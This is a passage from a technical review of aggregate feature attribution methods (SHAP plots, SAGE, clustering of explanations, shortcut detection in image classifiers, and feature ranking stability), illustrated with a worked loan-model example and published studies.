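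The study is small, and all its participants were experienced. Everyone saw the four rankings second, so some of the new doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. The interviews show that people became less confident, but they don't show that people understood the model better. Even so, the first set of materials already contained plots of every attribution, and most participants still described the model by the features at the top of one list.

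### Plots that keep every case

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the plot now called a beeswarm. Each feature has a row, and each case has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour runs from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. Dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. A reader can see the size, frequency and direction of a feature's effects.

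*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives an example with 9,932 people from a US health survey and a model of their risk of death over the following 20 years. In the row for systolic blood pressure, most dots are near zero and a long red tail extends to the right, so high blood pressure greatly raises the predicted risk for a minority of people. No similar tail extends to the left, so low blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk by much. The paper recommends these plots because they don't merge the size and the prevalence of an effect into one number. The rare flag would be easy to spot in such a plot, with a thick pile of dots just right of zero and a small group far to the left.

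A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from the SLDS research group at LMU Munich, shows one for a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The attribution of temperature rises until about 25°C and then falls. The bar chart of mean absolute attributions ranks temperature first but does not show this turning point.

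If cases with the same feature value have different attributions, the dots spread out vertically, which is a sign of an interaction. In the loan model, some applicants with high debts have an attribution of +0.1 for debt and others have −0.1. Colouring the dots by loan length separates the two groups completely. In the health survey, colouring by age shows that the model treats high blood pressure as more dangerous for the young.

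The 2018 paper also defines SHAP interaction values, which split a feature's attribution into a part due to that feature alone and parts it shares with each other feature. In the loan model, the part due to debt alone is zero in every case, and all of the ±0.1 comes from debt's combination with loan length.

These plots leave out little about a single feature, but they don't show which dots in different rows belong to the same person. They also take time to read. Okeson and colleagues point out that examining and comparing one plot per feature is too much work when there are hundreds of features, which is why developers turn to summary statistics.

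### Groups, representative cases and clusters

Averaging attributions within each group is a simple way to reveal differences between groups. The SHAP software, for example, can draw separate bars for men and women. If the bank averages only over applicants with the flag, the flag's mean absolute attribution is 0.392, nearly 20 times that of the common feature.

Comparing average attributions between groups that people choose works only if someone thinks of the right group. SHAP can also search for groups by fitting a decision tree that separates cases with different attributions. In an example from its documentation, a search for two groups in the Adult data separates people with low capital gains from people with high ones. A group's average also depends on whether the background data cover everyone or only that group.

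Another option is to show people a few complete rows of the table. LIME chooses them with a procedure called submodular pick. It first gives each feature an importance, which for text is the square root of the sum of its absolute attributions. A feature counts as covered once a chosen case gives it a nonzero attribution. The procedure then repeatedly adds the case whose newly covered features have the highest total importance, until it has as many cases as the user is willing to read. This greedy search always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

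In the study that introduced submodular pick, volunteers compared explanations of two text classifiers' predictions and judged which classifier would do better on new texts. They chose correctly more often when submodular pick had selected the six texts they saw than when the texts were chosen at random.

However, coverage is a weak requirement. In the loan model, all three features have nonzero attributions for every applicant, so any one applicant covers them all and a second adds no coverage. Applicant (1, 1, 1) alone would meet the requirement, but that applicant's attributions don't show that high debt lowers the score of half the applicants who have it. Submodular pick suits sparse explanations, such as those of texts, where each case involves only a few features.

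Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, criticise submodular pick for not showing how many cases each chosen explanation represents. Their own method, global attribution mapping, takes the absolute attributions of each case and rescales them to add up to 1. It then clusters all the cases, grouping those whose features rank similarly in importance and giving more weight to differences in the ranking of important features. The most central case of each cluster serves as its explanation, and the size of the cluster shows how common that explanation is.

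One test of the method used artificial data with two features, A and B. In half the cases only A predicted the label, and in the other half only B did. A neural network learned the task with 99 per cent accuracy. Among 2,000 test cases, the method found one cluster of 953 in which A had 93 per cent of the attribution and another of 1,047 in which B had 95 per cent. A single average would have given each feature about half the attribution, which describes almost none of the cases. When A was the predictive feature in 75 per cent of cases, the corresponding cluster contained 72 per cent of them.

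Taking absolute values loses information here too. After rescaling, all eight loan applicants have the same explanation, with 50 per cent for income, 25 per cent for debt and 25 per cent for loan length. The method would put them all in one cluster, even though debt has a positive attribution for some and a negative one for others. Clustering the signed attributions avoids this. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* clusters them for 2,000 people in the census data and finds distinct groups who have similar incomes predicted for similar reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues took a similar approach when they clustered the heatmaps of their image classifier. With any of these methods, the user must choose how many clusters to form, and if there are too few, a group as small as the flagged applicants may be merged into a larger one.

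### SAGE: sharing out the reduction in error

All the summaries so far describe how features move the score, whether or not the movement makes the score more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a method that measures accuracy instead. They call it SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It still uses the Shapley formula, but the payout is now the reduction in the model's prediction error over the whole dataset:

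v(S) = error when no features are known − error when the features in S are known

Measuring the error requires the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model is trying to predict. The mean absolute SHAP value never uses them. In practice, SAGE estimates the values by sampling:

1. Draw a random case together with its label, and put the features in a random order.
2. Start with the average prediction and compute its error for this case.
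3. Reveal the next feature. Fill in the features that are still unknown with values from background cases, average the resulting predictions and compute the new error.
4. Credit the drop in error to the feature just revealed. If the error rises, the credit is negative.
5. Continue until all features are known, then repeat with new cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

The averages also come with confidence intervals, so the user can stop the calculation once the intervals are narrow enough. Covert and colleagues found that this method needs 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model than explaining the error of each case separately and averaging the results.

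The loan model shows how the labels matter. Repayment is labelled 1 and default 0, and error is the average squared difference between the label and the score. In the first scenario, the scores are right, so 90 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.9 repay. In the second, the model is the same, but the combination of debt and loan length is unrelated to repayment, and the true chance of repayment is 0.7 for high earners and 0.3 for low earners.

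| Known features | Error if the scores are right | Error if only income matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Debt or loan length alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Debt and loan length | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Income and one of the other two | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.17 | 0.25 |

In the first scenario, the features together reduce the error by 0.08. Income always contributes 0.04, and debt and loan length share the other 0.04, so the SAGE values are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. In the second scenario, using debt and loan length increases the error by 0.04, which cancels the benefit of income. The SAGE values are 0.04, −0.02 and −0.02, and the model is no better than always predicting 0.5. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in both scenarios.

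Covert and colleagues used this sensitivity to labels to find corrupted inputs. They took a model that predicts whether a bank's marketing calls succeed, and altered one feature of the test data at a time. For instance, they shifted every month by one, or recorded call lengths in seconds instead of minutes. Accuracy fell, and a change in the altered feature's SAGE value pointed to the cause.

They also tested whether the summed SAGE values of a set of features predict how well a model trained on only those features performs. On five datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.99. SAGE came first or close to first each time, but shuffling one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy did almost as well, with correlations within 0.006 of SAGE's. The comparison left out mean absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show that SAGE predicts performance better than they do.

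SAGE can also be computed in a conditional or an interventional version. Covert and colleagues define it conditionally, but their algorithm fills in unknown features in the interventional way, so features that the model ignores get zero. The choice of version can change how features rank. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) explains a neural network that predicts income from census data. Under the interventional version, marital status was more important than a person's family relationship, such as husband. Under the conditional version, the two features were equally important because they are closely correlated.

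Frye and colleagues also show that plain averages become useful if one explains the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, instead of the score. This probability is the score for a loan that was repaid and 1 minus the score for a default. Attributions no longer cancel in the average, because a positive one now always means a movement towards the right answer. The averages add up to the increase in accuracy, where accuracy is the chance of being right if one draws each prediction at random with the model's probabilities. In the first loan scenario, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.66, and the averages are 0.08 for income and 0.04 each for debt and loan length.

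One can also apply SAGE without labels by using the model's full prediction in their place. The error then measures how far the expected score, given some of the features, is from the actual score. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical tools for this version. Its values add up to the variance of the score, so one can read them as percentages of that variance, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. For the loan model they are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The rare flag accounts for almost eight times as much variance as the common feature, so this measure ranks it first. But the percentages are the same in both loan scenarios, so they cannot show that debt and loan length make the predictions worse in the second.

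SAGE with labels does reveal this, but it is still an average over cases. Suppose the first scenario is true of employed applicants and the second of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. Debt then has a SAGE value of +0.02 in one group and −0.02 in the other, so its overall value is zero. It would seem to make no difference to accuracy, although using it improves accuracy for one group and reduces it for the other. The bank would have to compute the values for each group separately to find this out.

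## What have aggregate attributions revealed about real models?

*Explainable AI for Trees* made it practical to compute SHAP values for every case in a large dataset when the model is built from decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues published the final version in a journal as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). Their mortality model has 79 features, so the Shapley formula requires the expected score for 2^79 coalitions, or about 6 × 10^23. Sampling a subset of coalitions avoids this but leaves random errors in the attributions, and reducing them takes more runs of the model. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for their kidney data, sampling would need almost two days of processor time for the SHAP values and more than three years for the interaction values. Both figures are underestimates because they assume only one background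 case.

Sampling errors are a particular problem for aggregates that average absolute values, because positive and negative errors don't cancel as they do in a plain average. If a feature's true attributions are all close to zero and the estimates scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.01, the mean absolute value of the estimates will be about 0.008, however many cases one explains.

The algorithm for trees computes exact attributions without sampling. Each path through a tree involves only a few features, so the algorithm can go down every branch once and track what share of the coalitions would lead there, without listing them. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. The mortality model has 6,765 trees with at most four levels of questions, so each has at most 16 leaves, and one explanation takes roughly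 6,765 × 16 × 4², or 1.7 million, steps.

### What the medical models had learned

Lundberg and colleagues trained models on three datasets:

| Data | Cases | Features | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 1971–1974 | 14,407 people | 79 | Risk of death over 20 years |
| Study of chronic kidney disease | 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits | 333 | Kidney failure within four years |
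| Operating room records, 2012–2016 | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Length of the procedure |

In the mortality model, blood protein has a low mean absolute attribution, but its attribution is very large for a few people with high blood protein. As with high blood pressure, the rare large effects of medical measurements always raise the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues' explanation is that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long.

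Sex ranks second in this model, after age. Being a man adds about 0.6 to the logarithm of the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given time. This multiplies the hazard by about 1.8, as much as being about seven years older. The interaction values show that the difference between men and women is largest at around 60. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raises the hazard by 22 to 82 per cent, and the effect of high blood pressure is larger for the young.

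Clustering people by their SHAP values, instead of their raw measurements, produced groups whose members had similar risks for similar reasons. These groups included people with early-onset high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people. In the kidney model, the attributions varied mainly along two dimensions, one tracking blood creatinine, which shows how well the kidneys filter, and the other tracking urine protein, which shows kidney damage. Some patients were at high risk on only one of these dimensions, which supports the medical practice of measuring both.

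Doctors already knew about these groups and both kidney measurements. That makes the models more credible, but it doesn't show how often the same methods would mislead researchers who have no established knowledge to check the results against. The paper also calls its findings risk factors in the US population, but they are features that raise a model's estimate of risk, and nobody tested what happens to people whose blood protein changes.

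### Finding faults in a hospital model

The operating room model led to findings that people could check. Lundberg and colleagues trained it on the first year of records and ran it on the next three, as if a hospital were using it to plan its schedule. They divided the model's error among the features, as SAGE does, but separately for each procedure. Here a negative attribution means the feature made the prediction more accurate. Plotting these attributions over time shows when a feature stops being useful.

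To test the method, the researchers exchanged the codes of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, in the last third of the records. The model's overall error did not visibly change, because the two rooms accounted for only a small fraction of procedures. But the attribution for room 6 jumped from negative to positive when the codes were swapped. Monitoring how often each room appears in the data would have missed the fault if the two rooms were equally busy.

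The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The error due to the general anaesthesia feature spiked briefly soon after the simulated launch. According to the hospital's records, a broken link between two parts of the software had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly, as a feature marking operations for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, went from reducing the error to increasing it. The researchers found that the hospital had introduced new catheters and specialised staff, which made these operations shorter than the model predicted.

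In both cases, the attributions identified what to investigate, and evidence from the hospital established the cause. That evidence matters because a test at the usual 5 per cent level would flag about 109 of the model's 2,185 features even if none had a problem. The change in the atrial fibrillation feature is far too large to be such a false alarm, with a p-value of 5.4 × 10^−19. The method also requires the true outcome. A hospital knows the length of an operation within hours, but a lender may not know for years whether a loan will be repaid.

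### Four ways to recognise a horse

The best-known fault that attributions have exposed is a horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and compared it with a neural network. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision scores of 80 and 82 per cent, so the test results did not show that they worked differently.

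The researchers first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, images that show the attribution of each pixel. They then developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to search the whole dataset for such patterns:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink the heatmaps to 20 by 20 cells so that they are easy to compare.
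3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero, and each nearly separate group adds one close to zero, so a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues shows where the groups end.
5. Look at examples from each group to see what they have in common.

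For the Fisher vector classifier, this revealed four strategies for recognising horses. It relied on a horse with a rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, or on the tag in wide pictures. The photographs and the neural network's heatmaps did not form such clearly separate groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. The second test matters because removing something can damage a picture in ways that would confuse any classifier, but such damage is unlikely to make a classifier detect a horse in a picture of a car. By contrast, the neural network's score barely changed when they removed the tag.

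For horses, SpRAy's clustering recovered a fault that the researchers already knew about, but it also revealed one that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins of other images by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. Filling the margins differently changed its output considerably.

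The attribution method can affect what an aggregate reveals. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. They averaged LRP attributions over 500 moments and saw the tunnel become important as training progressed. They also applied sensitivity analysis, which measures how steeply the score changes with each pixel, to the same networks and moments. It gave the tunnel no weight at any stage.

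### Watermarks with and without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question whether a highlighted watermark shows that a model has learned to use it. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained neural networks on three versions of them:

- **Confounded:** a translucent watermark appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helps to tell them apart.
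- **Balanced:** it appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carries no information about the animal.
- **No watermark:** it never appears during training.

They then explained each network's predictions for the same test pictures, with and without the watermark. For each picture, they divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be clearly higher for the networks that could use the watermark as a clue.

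But the ratio was about 2 whenever the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of the training data. The following table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, a share known as R²:

| Attribution method | Watermark present or absent in the test picture | Confounded or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
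| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The last column is higher mainly because attributions to the watermark were highest in the networks trained without watermarks. Anyone who used these attributions to measure what a network had learned would have suspected the wrong networks.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous things are in the picture. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar images. They also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well as before, but gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less attribution than the same area got without the watermark. This makes sense for methods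 that multiply a slope by a pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, because a pixel coded near zero tends to get a small attribution.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, the attribution to brightness varied with the brightness of the test picture, whether or not brightness had been a clue during training.

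Clark and colleagues tested only one type of neural network, used each method's default settings, and did not test SHAP values for tabular data. Their ratio also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative. Signed averages might distinguish the networks better, because a network that has learned to associate watermarks with dogs should usually have attributions at the watermark that favour "dog", while a network from balanced training should not consistently favour either animal there. The ratio was consistently a little higher after confounded training than after balanced training, so the attributions did contain some information about what the networks had learned. But an auditor with only one network could not make this comparison.

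The finding about the horse classifier still holds, because it rests on what happened when the researchers removed and added the tag. Their heatmaps alone are weaker evidence than they once seemed. In their favour, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the tag while the neural network's heatmaps of the same pictures did not, so the tag's visibility cannot fully explain why it was highlighted. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two models, and Clark and colleagues found that different rules can give sharply different results, and even opposite ones after the colour reversal.

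An aggregate attribution therefore justifies a hypothesis that the model relies on a feature, and testing that hypothesis means changing the input or the data. Clark and colleagues easily detected the shortcut with such a test. They measured the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. When equal shares of the cat and dog test pictures had watermarks, this chance fell from 92 to 79 per cent for the confounded networks but stayed at 89 per cent for the balanced networks.

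### Recent findings that researchers tested

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a model that looks for manufacturing defects by measuring how far a product photo is from photos of flawless products. They averaged its attributions over all the defective test products and found that a large part of the defect score came from high frequencies, the finest detail in an image, including detail in the irrelevant background. This suggested that the model would fail if that detail disappeared.

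They tested this by switching to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths away the finest detail. The share of defects that the model missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though the photos were of higher quality. Versions of the model that were more exposed to irrelevant parts of the image lost more accuracy than less exposed versions, which makes the explanation more convincing than a drop in one model would.

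The same paper examines CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Explanations of why CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar highlighted a logo in the corner of both. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, and the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Editing every picture also let them measure the size of the effect on accuracy, which editing a single picture cannot do.

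Retraining a model on altered data answers a slightly different question. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. Researchers often remove the skull from such scans by computer, which leaves a sharp outline around the brain. The average heatmaps suggested that the networks relied on this outline. The researchers therefore trained new networks on scans reduced to pure black and white, which keep the shape of the brain but lose the shades of grey:

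| Training scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skull removed, shades of grey | 81.6% |
| Skull removed, black and white | 78.1–81.6%, depending on the cutoff |
| Skull left in, shades of grey | 71.1% |

The new networks reached this accuracy without grey shades, but that doesn't show what information the original network used. Their average heatmaps correlated only moderately with the original's (0.51 to 0.58). The black-and-white scans preserve signs of brain shrinkage, a genuine symptom of Alzheimer's disease, so the results can't distinguish reliance on this symptom from reliance on an artefact of removing the skull. Clark and colleagues' results also suggest that a sharp outline will attract attribution whether or not a network depends on it. Altering the outline in scans given to the original network would test more directly whether that network relies on it.

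In pictures of skin, plasters appear mostly next to harmless spots, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a spot is harmless. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out that masking such an artefact may also remove useful information, because it can cover part of the image the model needs. They use attributions and the network's internal activity to find artefacts, have experts judge them, then correct the model and evaluate it again. They applied this procedure to four medical datasets with both natural and planted artefacts.

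Researchers can test how well attributions detect a shortcut by planting one, because they then know the right answer. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies models that combine an image with text, and flags predictions in which the balance of attributions between the two is unusual. In tests with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, it flagged every prediction that followed a planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of those that followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. In one chest X-ray case, removing the planted shortcut, a hospital marker in the image, changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, which confirmed what the attributions suggested. But the tests used only 10 or 15 examples of each kind, and the reference data already included a few examples of each shortcut.

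*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut by adding a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images in steps of 10, and trains a classifier at each level. As the classifiers rely more on the block, their mean absolute attributions to real content should change. For TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to concepts such as "striped", the paper found no significant relationship between the two on either of its datasets. The correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. With only 11 classifiers per dataset, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, but an auditor could hardly rely on a method whose results change direction between datasets.

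A comparison model can show what attributions look like without the suspected shortcut. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, divide images into regions and rank the regions by their attributions over the whole dataset. They compare the rankings for the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the tested model's ranking differs from the balanced model's and resembles that of the model for sex, the regions that account for this pattern are candidates for a shortcut. An audit of a single network lacks this comparison, but the method requires that someone has already named the attribute and has enough data to balance it.

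Clustering heatmaps doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut in advance, but it works best when the shortcut looks similar in every image, such as a source tag that produces a bright spot in the same corner each time. A shortcut based on an object's size has no fixed position in the heatmaps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort images into groups for methods that correct shortcuts. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with datasets in which images without the shortcut were very rare.

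## Can features be ranked or dropped on the strength of their average attribution?

Many researchers simplify a model by ranking its features by average attribution (mean absolute SHAP value), keeping those at the top and dropping the rest. They often treat the order of the remaining features as a finding about their subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite examples from research on drinking water, ageing, invasive trees and the strength of concrete. But a feature with a low average can still have more than a slight effect on the model, and the order can change considerably if someone trains the model again.

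### A feature that gets zero although the model uses it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a two-feature model for data that lie on a ring, with no cases in the middle or the corners. The first feature has an interventional SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring, yet the model's output there clearly changes with that feature.

A smaller version is easy to work through by hand. Suppose each feature can be −1, 0 or 1, but only four combinations occur, all equally often. The table gives the model's score for every combination, with the four real ones in bold:

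| | Feature 2 = −1 | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = −1 | 0.8 | **0.4** | 0.8 |
| Feature 1 = 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.2 |

The average score of the real cases is 0.5. When feature 2 is 0, raising feature 1 from −1 to 1 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, so the model uses feature 1 on real cases.

The real case (1, 0) scores 0.6. If feature 1 becomes known first, the computation fills in feature 2 without regard to feature 1. Feature 2 is 0 half the time, which gives a score of 0.6, and −1 or 1 the other half, which gives 0.2. Feature 1 thus lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.4. If feature 2 becomes known first, the expected score stays at 0.5, and feature 1 then raises it to 0.6. Feature 1's two changes, −0.1 and +0.1, average to zero.

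The same cancellation happens for (−1, 0), and in the other two real cases feature 1 changes nothing in either order. Feature 1's mean absolute SHAP value is therefore exactly zero. Feature 2 gets +0.1 for the case that scores 0.6 and −0.1 for the case that scores 0.4, although feature 2 is 0 in both cases.

The scores in the corners of the table cause this. No real case falls there, but interventional SHAP includes those scores in its averages, and feature 1 has the opposite effect there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose their model's scores off the ring so that the effects would cancel exactly. Nothing in ordinary training favors such an exact cancellation, and the example doesn't show how often partial ones occur. But the example rules out any general guarantee that a feature with a low average is safe to drop.

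### Shuffling the columns first

The repair is to include the impossible combinations among the explained cases:

1. Take the table of data and shuffle each column separately. Every feature keeps its own values, but the links between features disappear.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows as background data.
3. Average the absolute values as usual.

In the small example, the corners make up a quarter of the shuffled rows. Feature 1 has an attribution of +0.2 or −0.2 in those rows and zero in the rest, so its average absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.05.

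Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the feature for any of them. They split the attribution into an average of expected scores over coalitions that include the feature and an average over coalitions that leave it out. The second average cannot depend on the feature's value, so if the two are always equal, the first cannot either. They then show that the model can be recovered from the first average without bringing the feature back in. This last step requires zeros for all the combinations, so zeros on the real cases alone are not enough.

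Real averages are small rather than zero, so a second theorem gives a bound. Suppose the model has d features and its scores lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled distribution is at most ε, there is a function g that does not use the feature and satisfies

average of [ f(x) − g(x) ]² < d²ε

The bound is weak for numbers that occur in practice. With ten features and ε = 0.001, the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which allows a typical error of √0.1, or about 0.32, on a score from 0 to 1. Always predicting the average score gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem guarantees nothing useful once ε reaches 0.0025. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.05 would require an ε of 0.000025 with ten features, and one a hundred times smaller with 100 features.

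The true error can be far below the bound. In the small example, the bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, while the best function without feature 1 always returns 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.025.

This error is also averaged over the shuffled data, not over real cases. If only 1 per cent of the shuffled rows contain combinations of feature values that really occur, the mean squared error could be 0.001 over all the rows but 0.1 on the real cases. The share of such rows tends to be smaller when the features are more strongly correlated.

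A high average after shuffling is hard to interpret because it may come entirely from impossible cases, as it does for feature 1 in the example. So the shuffled average is useful for deciding which features to drop, but it doesn't describe how the model treats real people.

The same repair works for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the expected scores of coalitions. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the computed averages are from those KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. Practitioners can shuffle the columns without changing the software.

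The theorems are about imitating an existing model without one of its inputs, but a developer usually wants to know whether a new model trained without the feature would predict as well. A feature with a high average attribution can still be dispensable. For example, if two features are always equal and the model uses only one of them, a model trained on the other would do just as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend their method as a first choice for dropping features. Where retraining is practical, a developer can find out directly by training a model without the feature and comparing the two models' errors on new cases.

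### Why correlated features change places

Shuffling doesn't help with the order of the features that remain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher average attribution.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
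- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair.

They proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose income has the higher average attribution in one trained model and the debt-to-income ratio has the higher average in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income. A stable ranking must then keep income on top for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt-to-income ratio on top, which is a contradiction.

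Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The logic is simple, and the main substantive claim is its premise that retraining can reverse the order. They call this premise the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The premise is easiest to justify for two features that are statistically interchangeable. Swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that predicts equally well, with their importances swapped. If training is random and doesn't favour either feature, each should rank higher half the time.

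Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the size of the difference between them matters. Let Δ be the difference between two features' importances, averaged over many retrained models, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the chance that a retrained model reverses the usual order depends only on Δ/σ:

| Δ/σ | Chance of a reversed order |
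|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |

Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It fitted well when Δ/σ was above 0.5. Below that, it predicted an average reversal rate of 40 per cent, but the observed rate was 18 per cent.

Correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it is. In the paper's data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order in the ranking never changed. The paper presents this dataset as a control, and its discussion correctly states that features must be both correlated and similarly important for their ranking to be unstable.

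### How strongly one feature can crowd out another

The paper also estimates how unequal the attributions of two similar features can become. Its main case is gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes much of the information that they share. With a correlation of ρ, only a share 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is independent of the first, so later trees have less reason to use it. The predicted ratio of their attributions is

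1 / (1 − ρ²)

This gives 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9.

The derivation assumes that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that each split captures all the feature's information. Neither assumption holds well. The attribution per split varied between features by about 35 per cent in trees with one split and by 66 per cent in trees with six levels. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of split counts of 5.3, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for one-split trees, 1.3 for trees with three levels and 1.9 for trees with six. Multiplying ρ² by a fitted factor of 0.6 brings the formula close to the data for one-split trees. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the impossibility proof doesn't depend on them.

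The ratio of two correlated features' attributions depends heavily on the type of model. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, can keep one feature and discard the other, so the ratio can be infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The two features then look almost equally important in every forest, but small random differences can still determine which ranks first.

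### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a dataset of breast tumours with 30 features, using XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. Two features, worst perimeter and worst area, describe the size of the largest cell nuclei and have a correlation of 0.98. Their order had a flip rate of 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that coin tosses would produce. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ more in importance, and their flip rate was only 2 per cent.

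Some of the instability came from the evaluation rather than the models, because each model had its own test cases. In this experiment, 162 of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10 per cent. When all the models had the same training and test cases, the number fell to 102.

For the ranking to change, retraining must also involve some randomness or new data. XGBoost produced the same ranking all 50 times when its random sampling of rows and columns was switched off. Training each model on a different 80 per cent of the data brought the instability back, with 45 unstable pairs. The ranking can therefore change when a company updates its model with new customers, even if its software is deterministic.

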